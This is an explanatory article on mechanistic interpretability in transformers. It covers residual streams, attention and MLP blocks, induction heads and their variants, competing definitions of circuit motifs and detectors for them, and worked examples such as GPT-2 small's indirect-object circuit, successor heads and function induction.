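# Recurring Circuit Motifs in Transformers and the Tools That Detect Them

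## Transformers, circuits and the idea of a recurring motif

A language model such as GPT-2 or Claude is a very large collection of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. No programmer writes the procedure the model ends up using. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover this procedure by tracing the arithmetic inside a trained model and describing in human terms how it produces an output. Researchers repeatedly find the same small mechanisms in different models and in different places within one model. They call such a recurring pattern of computation a motif. If motifs are real and common, a researcher who understands one will find every model that contains it easier to understand, and a program could look for it in new models without anyone repeating the original analysis.

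### Inside a transformer

Nearly all of this work concerns the transformer, the neural network design behind current AI assistants. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of, say, 50,000 entries. At each token, it predicts the next one.

The model first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every later part of the model reads from and adds to. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own. Attention heads and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) blocks do the processing. A layer usually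 has several heads working in parallel, followed by one MLP block, and GPT-3 has 96 such layers.

Because every component only adds to the stream, the vector that comes out at the end is a plain sum:

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_{\text{token}} + \sum_{c} \text{output}_c$$

where $c$ runs over all the components. A last matrix converts this vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a higher logit means a higher predicted probability. The sum is what makes transformers comparatively easy to take apart. Up to a rescaling step, a researcher can work out how much a single head added to the logit of a single word.

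Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head spreads a total weight of one over that position and the earlier ones, and researchers say that it "attends" to wherever the weight is large. Two matrices govern a head. The QK matrix (for query and key) sets where it attends, by giving a score to each pair of a destination position $i$ and a source position $j$:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j$$

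The destination supplies the query and the source supplies the key. A function called softmax turns the scores into the weights $A_{ij}$. The OV matrix (for output and value) then sets what the head writes when it attends there:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

Elhage and colleagues stress that these two jobs are separable. With the attention weights held fixed, everything else a head does is linear. They also note that a head is narrow, often 64 or 128 dimensions, while the residual stream is much wider. Two heads can therefore write to the stream without disturbing each other, or one can write to the same dimensions that a later one reads from, in which case the heads compose.

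An MLP block works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector by one matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix:

$$\text{output} = W_2\, \sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

The numbers in the middle are the block's neurons, and there are typically four times as many neurons as stream dimensions. MLP blocks hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. They are also harder to interpret than heads. Elhage and colleagues left them out of the toy models they used for most of their work, and called this a major weakness.

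### Features, circuits and experiments on them

Single neurons are often a poor unit for describing what a model represents, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on image-recognition networks, shows a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction in the activations (the numbers the network computes on a given input) and letting the directions overlap a little. Researchers therefore often work with features instead of neurons. A feature is a direction that stands for one recognisable property. Researchers commonly find features by training a sparse dictionary, a second network that rebuilds each activation vector from a few directions in a very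 long list.

A circuit is a subgraph of a model's computation that is causally responsible for a given behaviour. Its nodes may be components, neurons or features, and this choice of unit, known as granularity, changes what the circuit looks like. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also distinguishes circuits that cover a whole task from circuits that trace the model's answer to one prompt. Attribution graphs, which record how strongly one feature drives another on a single prompt, are of the second kind.

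Testing whether a part is causally responsible requires experiments. The simplest is ablation, which removes a part's contribution to see how the model's performance changes. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that deleting an important part should damage performance on the task, while deleting an unimportant one should not. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) lists several ways to delete a part, including replacing its activation with zeros or with its average over many inputs. The choice matters because zeros also remove any constant that the rest of the model depends on, so zero ablation can make a model fail even when the deleted part had no particular role in the task.

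Activation patching is more pointed. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it as overwriting some activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. Take the sentence "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", which the model should finish with "Mary". In a second version Mary does the giving and the answer is "John". A researcher runs both, copies the output of one head from the second run into the first, and measures how far the gap between the logits for "Mary" and "John" moves. Written out, the effect of patching a part $S$ on input $x$ is

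$$s_S(x) = M(x) - M(x_{S \leftarrow \tilde{h}})$$

where $M$ is the measure of performance, here the logit gap, and $\tilde{h}$ is the activation brought in from the other run. If one head is enough to flip the answer, its output carried the information about who gave what to whom. (This kind of sentence is a standard test in the field, under the name indirect object identification.) The vocabulary is untidy: the same technique also goes by causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation.

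Neither experiment is conclusive by itself. An ablation that changes nothing may only mean that another head has compensated, and GPT-2 small has such backup heads for the task about Mary and John. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in the behaviour.

### The induction head

The best-known motif is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Elhage and colleagues found it in toy transformers with two layers of attention heads and no MLP blocks. For example, if a story has already used an unusual surname that spans several tokens, an induction head raises the probability of the second token when the first appears again.

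Suppose a model must predict the next token in the sequence A B C A, where each letter is a token. The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. The earlier one, a previous-token head, attends one step back at every position and writes a vector encoding the previous token into the residual stream. The later one, the induction head, uses those vectors as its keys.

| Position | Token | What the previous-token head adds | Does it match the query "A" from position 4? |
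|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing useful | no |
| 2 | B | "A came before" | yes |
| 3 | C | "B came before" | no |
| 4 | A | "C came before" | no |

At position 4, the induction head's query encodes the current token, A. Only the key at position 2 matches, so most of the attention goes to that position, which holds the token B. The head's OV matrix copies whatever token the head attends to, which raises the logit for B, and the model predicts B.

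The formula for attention scores shows where the match comes from. The previous-token head has added $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} x_{j-1}$ to the stream at position $j$, and so the induction head's score for that position gains the term

$$x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, x_{j-1}$$

The product of the two middle matrices has to make this large when the tokens at $i$ and $j-1$ are the same. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the earlier head's output enters through the later head's key. Without it, a head that searched for A would attend to position 1, where A itself is, and copy A. The need for an earlier head is also why they found induction heads in two-layer models but not in one-layer models. When there is no earlier match, the head attends to the first token by default and has little effect.

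They also mention a second way to build the same behaviour, which is possible in models that store each token's position in the residual stream. An earlier head can fetch the position of the previous A, and the later head then attends to the position after it. The two designs cannot be told apart from their outputs alone.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define the induction head by what it does, because they want to study larger models, whose weights are much harder to read directly. They feed a model a sequence of random tokens, then repeat it. A head qualifies if it attends back to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and if its output raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Random tokens make this a hard test because knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. The scores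 that programs now use to identify induction heads grew out of the same idea.

Their larger thesis was that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which they defined as the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text. They followed 34 transformers through training and ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. Induction heads formed early, in a short window, and in-context learning improved sharply in the same window. When the team changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted with them. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. The team rated its evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models as only correlational. There is much better evidence that induction heads exist in large models than for any figure for how much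 they explain.

The term "induction" has also come to cover at least two mechanisms in the same model. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes concept-level induction heads, which attend to the ends of multi-token words and copy the whole word or its meaning. These work alongside the token-level heads described above. Ablating the token-level heads made models paraphrase passages that they would otherwise have copied word for word.

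### Where the word "motif" came from

The term came to this field from research on image models. Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, had spent thousands of hours studying the neurons of InceptionV1, an image classifier. Their paper *Zoom In* made three claims, which they labelled speculative: features are the basic units of neural networks, weights connect features into circuits, and analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. They called the third claim universality.

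Between its second and third claims, "Zoom In" briefly describes circuit motifs, abstract patterns that appear repeatedly in the circuits it examines. One is equivariance, as in a family of curve detectors whose weights rotate with the angle each neuron detects. Another is unioning over cases. InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along two separate pathways that inhibit each other, then joins the pathways in neurons that respond to both. The paper also counts superposition as a motif. In its example, the network builds a clean car detector in one layer and then spreads it over neurons that mostly detect dogs in the next. Systems biologists already used "motif" for wiring patterns that recur in gene-regulation and neural networks, and Nick Cammarata, a co-author, made the connection.

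None of these is much like an induction head, which is a short algorithm with a definite input and output. Equivariance is a symmetry in a set of weights, and superposition is a way of storing features. The word "motif" was used loosely from the start. Elhage and colleagues brought it to transformers the next year, when they said they aimed to find "simple algorithmic patterns, motifs, or frameworks" in small models that might then apply to larger ones.

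That hope depends on universality, and Olah and colleagues called their evidence for it "anecdotal". They had seen curve detectors, and detectors for boundaries between fine and coarse texture, in several image networks, including AlexNet and InceptionV1. If universality held in its strongest form, they wrote, researchers could create something like a periodic table of visual features. If it mostly did not hold, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that these stopped changing every year.

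Barez and colleagues divide the universality claim into a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, models converge on the same algorithms or computational patterns, however they encode them. In the strong form, their internal representations converge too. They find decent support for the weak form, which is all a motif requires, while the case for the strong form rests on similarity measures that recent studies have found fragile.

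A direct test is to train the same model again from a different random start. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained each of their smaller GPT-style designs 50 times and versions of GPT-2 small five times. They matched each head to the head in the same layer of another run with the most similar attention pattern, averaged over a set of prompts. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5. Allowing matches from any layer raised the scores only slightly. Training with a different form of weight decay, which discourages large weights, made heads considerably more stable. A head in the middle of one model may therefore have no close match in another run. This is a bigger problem for a catalogue of individual heads than for motifs, because two heads can both perform induction on repeated text and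 still attend quite differently on other text.

Two papers from June 2026 bear on the weak form more closely. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* compares language models of about a billion parameters on the indirect object task and finds that the heads carrying the causal signal, and even their type of attention pattern, differ between models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares circuits within each model, found separately for inputs from different frequency bands. The odds of belonging to the core that these circuits share were 3.7 to 14.4 times as high for previous-token heads as for other heads. In Pythia-1.4b, all 25 heads with the standard induction pattern belonged to the core. The small copying mechanism therefore seems to recur reliably, while a whole circuit for a more elaborate task may not recur from one model to another.

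### A list of detectors to build

Around the start of 2023, Neel Nanda, a co-author of both original induction-head papers, published a long list of open problems in mechanistic interpretability. In the part on techniques, tooling and automation, he turned the idea of a motif into a practical programme by calling for detectors, procedures that take a model and score how closely each part of it fits a given motif.

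Nanda had already run identical code over 40 models and charted the induction heads in all of them. The list proposed extending this to other known types. One proposal was a detector that could tell the two designs of induction head apart. Another was to detect the various heads in the GPT-2 small circuit for indirect objects, such as the name movers, which copy the right name to the output, and the backups that stand in for them. Other entries covered heads that fetch facts, neurons that respond to particular three-token sequences, and pairs of heads that compose. For these pairs, Nanda suggested starting from the composition scores of Elhage and colleagues, but said they did not seem to work well on the indirect-object circuit.

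The most ambitious entry combined the pieces into a "wiki" covering many models, with information on every head and scores for how well it fits each category. A first version needed only saved tables, with a row for each head and a column for each metric. Nanda noted that a detector for a single type of circuit is easier to build than a general method and still useful, but a general method could find circuits that nobody has thought of.

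In the same post, Nanda warned against automating too early. He counted only about three well-understood circuits in real language models and thought it plausible that researchers should wait until they had at least 20 varied ones. He worried that researchers who skip the slow work of understanding circuits can easily build a tool whose results look convincing but are wrong, with no known answer to check them against. Olah and colleagues had given similar advice in 2020, when they expected that motifs might one day matter more than individual circuits but wanted a solid stock of understood circuits first. Nanda proposed testing and refining the tools on known circuits, using the refined tools to look for new ones, and then studying those new circuits by hand before trusting the tools further.

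## What should count as a motif

Building one of the detectors on Nanda's list first requires a definition of "motif" precise enough to program. Researchers have used the word in at least five senses, and each leads to a different detector.

The narrowest kind of motif is the role of a single attention head. Examples include previous-token heads, induction heads, and duplicate-token heads (which attend to an earlier copy of the current token). To detect a role, a program runs the model on test inputs and scores each head by where it attends and which logits it raises.

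A motif can also be an algorithm that several parts carry out in sequence, such as a previous-token head feeding an induction head. The unit is then the whole chain. The program has to show that the later head reads the earlier head's output, in addition to finding high scores for each head separately.

In systems biology, a motif is a wiring pattern. The standard example is the feedforward loop, in which A influences C both directly and through B, whatever A, B and C stand for. A detector counts how often the pattern occurs in a graph and compares that with how often it occurs in a set of randomised graphs, called the null model.

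Other work looks for a shared geometry, meaning that models lay out a quantity along the same curve or surface and transform it in the same way. The cleanest example is modular addition, the task of adding $a$ and $b$ and keeping the remainder after division by $n$. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) puts forward the hypothesis that several network designs approximate one map. Each number becomes a point on a circle, so a pair of numbers is a point on a torus (the surface of a doughnut), and the network sends it to the point on a circle whose angle is the sum:

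$$\big(P(\alpha),\, P(\beta)\big) \mapsto P(\alpha+\beta), \quad \text{where } P(\theta) = (\cos\theta,\, \sin\theta),\; \alpha = \tfrac{2\pi a}{n},\; \beta = \tfrac{2\pi b}{n}$$

A detector in this sense fits the map to a network's activations, whichever layers happen to compute it.

Finally, some researchers start from tasks and look for a set of parts shared by the circuits for several tasks. *Beyond Patching* (2026) sorts a model's units into universal, family-shared and task-specific ones by how much the subspaces they work in overlap. This kind of detector needs circuits for several tasks before it can score anything, but nobody has to know what the shared parts do.

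### Induction under the five senses

Comparing the classic two-head design with its relatives reveals the disagreements. One relative, the pointer-based design, works with stored positions. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes its earlier head as a duplicate-token head whose output enters the induction head's query instead of its key. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of this design in GPT-2, where the induction head in effect rotates the position embedding forward by one token.

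Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, found another relative of the induction head in small attention-only diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens anywhere in a text instead of predicting the next one. The mask hides the token that a classic induction head would match on, so these models match on its neighbours instead. Heads in the first layer write the left and right neighbours of each position into the residual stream. Heads in the next layer find the position whose neighbours match those of the mask and copy its token. This mechanism works about equally well whether the source is before or after the mask.

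| Sense | Classic and pointer-based | Classic and diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Role of a head | Same: both attend to the token after the earlier copy | Same job, but the usual test fails because there is no visible current token |
| Algorithm | Different: one matches tokens, the other computes a position | Similar steps, but an earlier head feeds the query as well as the key |
| Wiring shape | Same: a feedforward loop | Same: a feedforward loop |
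| Shared geometry | Different: comparing token identities, or shifting along positions | Probably the same: comparing token identities |
| Reuse across tasks | No verdict without circuits for several tasks | No verdict without circuits for several tasks |

The feedforward loop forms because token embeddings reach the induction head both directly and through an earlier head. Any head that composes with an earlier one while still reading the embeddings has this shape, so a wiring detector would collect many pairs of heads unrelated to induction. The shape also depends on how one draws the graph. If each token position has its own node and one traces only token identities, the loop disappears, because the first A goes through the previous-token head while B goes straight to the induction head.

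### Structure or function

Elhage and colleagues define induction heads by mechanism, while Olsson and colleagues define them by two behavioural scores. *Some common confusion about induction heads*, a forum post that draws on six months of research at the AI safety lab Redwood Research, objects that people conflate the two. Writers introduce induction heads with the two-head mechanism and then credit them with most in-context learning, although the evidence for that claim concerns heads that Olsson and colleagues had selected by score. Nobody had shown that those heads in large models work by the two-head mechanism. The post adds that even in two-layer models, many more paths contribute than the mechanism includes.

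The post's best example comes from GPT-2 small. Four heads in the indirect object identification circuit rank in the top 10% on both induction scores. Two of them are name movers. The other two sit several layers earlier and influence the name movers through intermediate heads. A detector based on the scores gives all four the same label. The post suggests that random tokens leave a head nothing else useful to respond to, so a head that does something more complicated on ordinary text performs induction instead. The scores also miss some heads in GPT-2 small that depend heavily on distant context, according to a comment by the post's author.

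Defining the motif by its structure causes the opposite error of missing real instances. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) traced an induction circuit in a two-layer transformer and found that its queries, keys and values ran mainly through the first MLP block, which the textbook version does not need. A detector that required a direct path from one head to the other would reject this circuit, even though it performs the same essential computation.

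Biologists have already debated whether a motif's structure determines its function. *Network motifs* (Ingram, Stumpf and Stark, 2006) simulated five variants of the bi-fan, in which two regulators each control the same two targets, under steady and pulsed inputs. It found a wide range of behaviour and concluded that structure does not determine function. Ten years later, *Form and function in gene regulatory networks* (Ahnert and Fink, 2016) examined all 104 three-node motifs and argued in reply that structure does determine some higher-level properties, such as the variety of cycles a network can settle into. These results are compatible, because wiring can limit what a circuit can do without determining what it does in a particular place. Detecting a shape alone therefore doesn't justify giving it a functional name.

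### How abstract a description may be

A vague enough description fits every model. *S^3martCirc* (2026) observes that circuits for two different tasks both contain previous-token and mover heads, then groups all such functions under two headings, computational transformation and information propagation. These headings may help readers interpret a circuit diagram, but they are useless as motifs because almost any part of any transformer does one or the other.

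Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, make the problem precise by counting two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. If a circuit serves as its own interpretation, only an exact copy matches it, while if the interpretation is a single box from input to output, any model with the right outputs matches. Neither extreme is useful, so an interpretation has to specify particular intermediate variables.

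A claim that a network implements an algorithm must also limit how the algorithm's variables can map onto the network. Researchers usually test such a claim by pairing each variable with some part of the model's activations, then patching that part to check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the pairing can be an arbitrarily complicated function, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm. In their experiments, language models with random weights scored 100% on this test for an indirect object task algorithm, even though they could not do the task at all. Allowing only linear functions avoids the problem but assumes that models encode information linearly.

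Modular addition shows how much the choice of level matters in practice. Write $\mathbf{E}_a$ and $\mathbf{E}_b$ for the points on the circle that stand for $a$ and $b$. Some networks compute the first quantity below and others the second:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{clock}} = \left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi(a+b)}{n},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi(a+b)}{n}\right) \qquad \mathbf{h}_{\text{pizza}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{E}_a + \mathbf{E}_b)$$

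*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) treats these as two algorithms, because the clock has to multiply its inputs while the pizza needs only an absolute value. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) regard them as two implementations of one abstract algorithm. They found that networks do something similar to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, but approximate. In the exact case, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 on division by 7 and remainder 10 on division by 13 is 10. In the network, neurons of each frequency narrow the answer to a different set of candidates, and the right answer is where the sets overlap.

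This description is specific enough to test, because it implies that the number of distinct frequencies should grow only with the logarithm of $n$. McCracken and colleagues confirmed this for clocks, pizzas and multi-layer perceptrons, over a wide range of prime and composite $n$.

Similarity can also come in degrees. Sun and Toneva hand-coded six ways to check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, made 100 variants of each, and compared their internal representations. The four methods that sort the numbers had an average similarity of 0.43 to one another and 0.01 to the two that count duplicates. A detector could therefore report how close a match is instead of a yes or no.

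### Units, recurrence and chance

The size of the units limits what a detector can find. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) gives a reason to use units smaller than the usual heads and MLP blocks. In five-layer transformers trained on a two-step version of induction, a search over directions finer than whole heads recovered the four units of a textbook design. In one of the models, it also kept three helper units that head-by-head methods would have missed. Removing them cut the isolated circuit's accuracy from 0.922 to 0.594.

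Researchers can test a circuit by keeping only its specified connections, or by keeping every outgoing connection from its specified components. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* finds that the second, more lenient test inflates a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A motif defined as a list of heads can therefore pass the lenient test even when the connections in its diagram would fail the stricter one.

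Anyone claiming that a motif recurs also has to specify what it recurs across, such as inputs or random seeds. For different inputs to one task, the same paper extracted 75 circuits from five models and found different connections in each, yet the connections found for common words also worked for rare ones, and vice versa. On a control task with two different rules, the method did detect the difference. For the original task, comparing lists of connections would have suggested separate mechanisms where there was one. Across random seeds, Catruna and Radoi found the same organisation in all six diffusion models they analysed, although the index numbers of the heads involved changed.

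Recurring across model families is a harder test for a motif than recurring within one, so finding a motif in every Pythia model doesn't show that it recurs in transformers generally. On the indirect object task, Sun and Toneva measured an average similarity of 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but only 0.13 between the two. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for modular arithmetic are 52 to 82% alike in structure across GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, but cautions that much broader evidence is needed to call such motifs universal.

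The remaining choice is how rare a pattern must be, although rarity alone doesn't show that a head has been labeled correctly. In *The Anxiety of Influence*, Balogh (2026) looked for heads in GPT-2 small that test whether a token has appeared before. Four heads attended to a repeated token's first occurrence 51 to 146 times as strongly as to a baseline position, while the next highest ratio was 2.7. None of 10,000 random groups of four heads matched their average, and a model with random weights had no such heads. But one of the four was mislabeled. When Balogh held the length of the text fixed, it responded to every new token as if it were a repeat, just as ordinary heads did, because it attended to all earlier text, including repeats.

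### Heads with several roles, and near-copies

In principle, one head can take part in several computations, and several heads can share one. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* points out that a stable pattern may appear only after the heads' outputs are added in the residual stream. A detector that scores heads one at a time would then miss the function they perform together.

A head's role can also change with the input. Olsson and colleagues described some induction heads that act as translation heads when a text repeats a sentence in several languages, tracking the matching word despite differences in word order. Tests on random tokens would not reveal this behaviour. Conversely, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites work by Franco and colleagues in which the same name mover carries entirely different signals for different prompt templates while doing the same job. It therefore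 makes sense to attach the label to a head together with a type of input, and to say how much of the head's behaviour on ordinary text the label covers.

Similar head types need tests that can distinguish them. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads attend to neighbouring positions, so a test that only measured attention near a token's earlier occurrence would not distinguish them. Balogh found no overlap in GPT-2 small between the membership-testing heads and the 16 induction heads. The boundary between membership-testing heads and duplicate-token heads is less clear. Membership-testing heads scored 0.70 on an index of how broadly they respond to repeated tokens, against 0.49 for heads described as only duplicate-token heads. That description implies that some heads are both, so one could reasonably list these as one type or two.

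The attention pattern doesn't distinguish classic from pointer-based induction, since both attend to the same place. They differ in the earlier head they rely on. Ablating the previous-token heads should disable classic induction and largely spare the pointer-based kind, and ablating the duplicate-token heads should do the opposite. Real models may mix the two, so a detector should be able to report that both are present.

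### Products of training or categories of researchers

The case that motifs are real rests on structure that nobody built in by hand. In each of Catruna and Radoi's six models, one head attending to the left neighbour and one attending to the right dominated the first layer, followed by four or five induction heads. Those induction heads put 0.25 to 0.70 of their attention on the correct source, against about 0.03 for the next-highest head, so they are clearly separated from the rest. The ability appeared abruptly in training and never in single-layer models, as one would expect from the mechanism. Sutter and colleagues found that as training goes on, increasingly simple functions are enough to match a model to the algorithm for indirect objects. Training therefore seems to create structure that simple functions can capture, even though complex enough functions could have matched the model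 to the algorithm from the start.

The case against realism is that the motifs researchers find depend on their methods and vocabulary. Repeated runs of one search algorithm return different circuits for the same computation, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares the connections that vary to spandrels, the biologists' term for by-products that look like adaptations. For modular addition, researchers first announced one general algorithm, then found networks that seemed to use others, and later grouped several of these under a more abstract heading, though the networks had not changed. Familiar templates can also omit parts that matter a great deal, such as the helpers in the two-step induction circuit.

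To test whether a motif is a product of training or just a convenient category, researchers could fix a definition on one family of models and run the detector unchanged on models with different architectures and training data. The motif is probably a product of training if the scores fall into two clear groups and swapping the matched parts' intermediate values between inputs doesn't change the behaviour. If the scores form a continuum with an arbitrary cutoff, or if another way of dividing up the same model predicts the effects of ablations equally well, the category is mostly a convenience. So far, the cleanest evidence for real motifs comes from small models, where each head has fewer functions.

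### A checklist for defining a motif

Another person can build a detector only if the definition settles all of these choices beforehand. The right-hand column settles them for classic induction.

| What to state | Example: classic induction |
|---|---|
| Sense of "motif" | An algorithm that two heads carry out in sequence |
| Units | Attention heads at particular token positions; an MLP block may lie on the path between them |
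| Steps and intermediate variables | Write the previous token's identity at each position; match it to the current token; raise the logit of the token at the matching position |
| What may vary | Layer, head number, how many heads share a step, whether the match covers more than one token |
| Permitted mapping from variables to activations | Linear only |
| Inputs | Repeated random tokens, and repeated names in ordinary text |
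| Causal test | Ablating the earlier head sharply reduces the later head's attention to the match and the logit of the copied token |
| Near-copies to exclude | Duplicate-token heads, which attend to the copy itself; pointer-based induction, where the earlier head feeds the query |
| Comparison for chance, and cut-off | The same architecture with random weights; a cut-off chosen before scoring any new model |
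| Scope of the claim | Several random seeds in each of at least two model families |
| Result that would refute it | High scores on random tokens with no causal effect on repeated names in ordinary text |

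## From one worked-out circuit to a general pattern

A definition as detailed as the one above usually starts with a single circuit that somebody worked out by hand. The researcher picks a narrow task in which each prompt has one right answer and can be paired with a nearly identical prompt that has a different answer. Patching between the paired prompts shows which components and token positions carry the difference. The researcher then tests each component separately to find where it attends, what it writes and which later component reads the result. Next, the researcher removes task-specific details from the description, so that "copies the name Mary" becomes "copies whatever token it attends to". Finally, the researcher looks for the same pattern in other tasks and models.

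### Head roles in the indirect object circuit

The best-known example of the early steps is GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification, the task about Mary and John. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) generated sentences for this task from 15 templates. The model preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average. The partner prompts used three unrelated names instead, which kept the grammar but removed the information needed to answer.

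Their main tool was path patching, a more selective form of activation patching. Ordinary patching of a head changes everything downstream of it. Path patching carries the change to a chosen receiver only along routes that don't pass through other attention heads, then runs the rest of the model as usual. This isolates what one head contributes directly to another.

Wang and colleagues began with the logits as the receiver and worked backwards. A few late heads had a large direct effect on the logits, and the ones that favoured the right answer attended mostly to "Mary". To check whether these heads copy names in general, the team passed many names through the heads' OV matrices. The input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. They called these heads name movers, made the heads' queries the next receiver, and kept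 working backwards until they had identified 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | What it does in the example | The role without the names |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Write "John came before" at the token after the first "John" | Pass a token's identity one position forward |
| Duplicate-token heads | Attend from the second "John" to the first | Write the position of the current token's earlier occurrence |
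| Induction heads | Attend from the second "John" to the token after the first | Supply the same position by a different route |
| S-inhibition heads | Attend from the end to the second "John" and turn the name movers away from "John" | Change another head's query so that it avoids a token or position |
| Name movers | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit | Copy the attended token to the output |
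| Negative name movers | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit | Push down the attended token |
| Backup name movers | Copy "Mary" if the name movers are missing | Replace a missing head |

The induction heads passed the usual tests on repeated random tokens, but in this circuit their output surprisingly serves as a pointer to the first "John". When Wang and colleagues altered the position information from the induction and duplicate-token heads, the logit gap shrank at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name while keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. A head's role therefore depends on what later heads do with its output, which can't be determined by testing the head alone.

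The circuit reproduced 87% of the model's average logit gap. It also suggested a way to cause errors. When the team added a sentence that repeated "Mary" too, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. But the account was incomplete, because a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. The team also left the MLP blocks unexplained, although the model could not do the task without those after the first layer.

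Wang and colleagues took only a preliminary look at a second model, GPT-2 medium. As in GPT-2 small, only a few heads directly affected the output, but some of them attended to neither name. Later researchers found that much of the GPT-2 small circuit is also used for another task, which is better evidence for reusable roles than the original circuit alone.

### Successor heads

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, took a role that makes sense across many tasks and looked for it in many models. A successor head maps an item to the next one in an order, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday" or "first" to "second". The path is short enough to write as one expression. For an input token $t$, with embedding $W_E t$, the head's direct effect on the logits is

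$$W_U\, W_{OV}\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E t)$$

where $\mathrm{MLP}_0$ is the first MLP block and $W_U$ converts the result into logits. A head passes for a token if the correct successor gets a higher logit than every other item in the same sequence. The successor score is the share of tokens for which it passes, over eight sequences including numbers, months, days and letters. A successor head is one that scores above one half. Gould and colleagues found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2, in models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters.

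They then studied the best-scoring head in Pythia-1.4b to find out how one head could handle so many sequences. A sparse dictionary trained on the output of the first MLP block contained features for the last digit of an item's position in its sequence. "2", "32" and "February" share one of these features. A linear probe trained only on numerals recovered the last digit for 94 of 102 tokens from the other sequences. The features also affect the output. Subtracting the feature for 5 from the representation of "fifth" and adding the feature for 7 makes the head favour "eighth".

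This explanation doesn't cover everything the head is scored on, since the same arithmetic failed for days and letters. When the new digit was larger than the old one, the arithmetic worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 but only 53% for months. It worked less well when the new digit was smaller, because the head is biased towards larger numbers. Changing the 5 in "35" to a 3, for example, tended to produce "43" instead of the expected "33". The head evidently uses some other numerical information as well.

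In 128 passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text, succession accounted for about 38% of the improvement in prediction that the head provided. Its other uses included completing acronyms, such as predicting "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager (". Labelling it a successor head because of its successor score would be correct but would leave out much of what it does.

### Induction applied to a function

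Ordinary induction copies a token. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) studied off-by-one addition, a task where copying isn't enough. The prompt gives examples such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, then asks for 3+3. A model that has picked up the rule answers 7 rather than 6. The team tested six models on prompts in which the answer did not appear among the examples. All six performed the task to some extent and improved with more examples.

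Ye and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma-2 9B, a Google model, and paired each prompt with one containing correct sums. Using path patching back from the logits, they found ten heads with an effect above 2%, a cut-off chosen to keep the number manageable. Six of these heads attend from the final "=" to the answers in the earlier examples, and they named these function induction heads. The other four are in the last two layers, and their exact role is unclear. Patching back another step, they found eight previous-token heads, which attend from each example's answer to the "=" just before it.

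Ye and colleagues suggest this explanation. By the time the model reaches the "=" in "1+1=", its early layers have prepared the answer 2. The next token is 3, and the previous-token heads bring information from the "=" to that position, where the mismatch between 2 and 3 becomes available. The function induction heads then carry the "+1" to the new sum.

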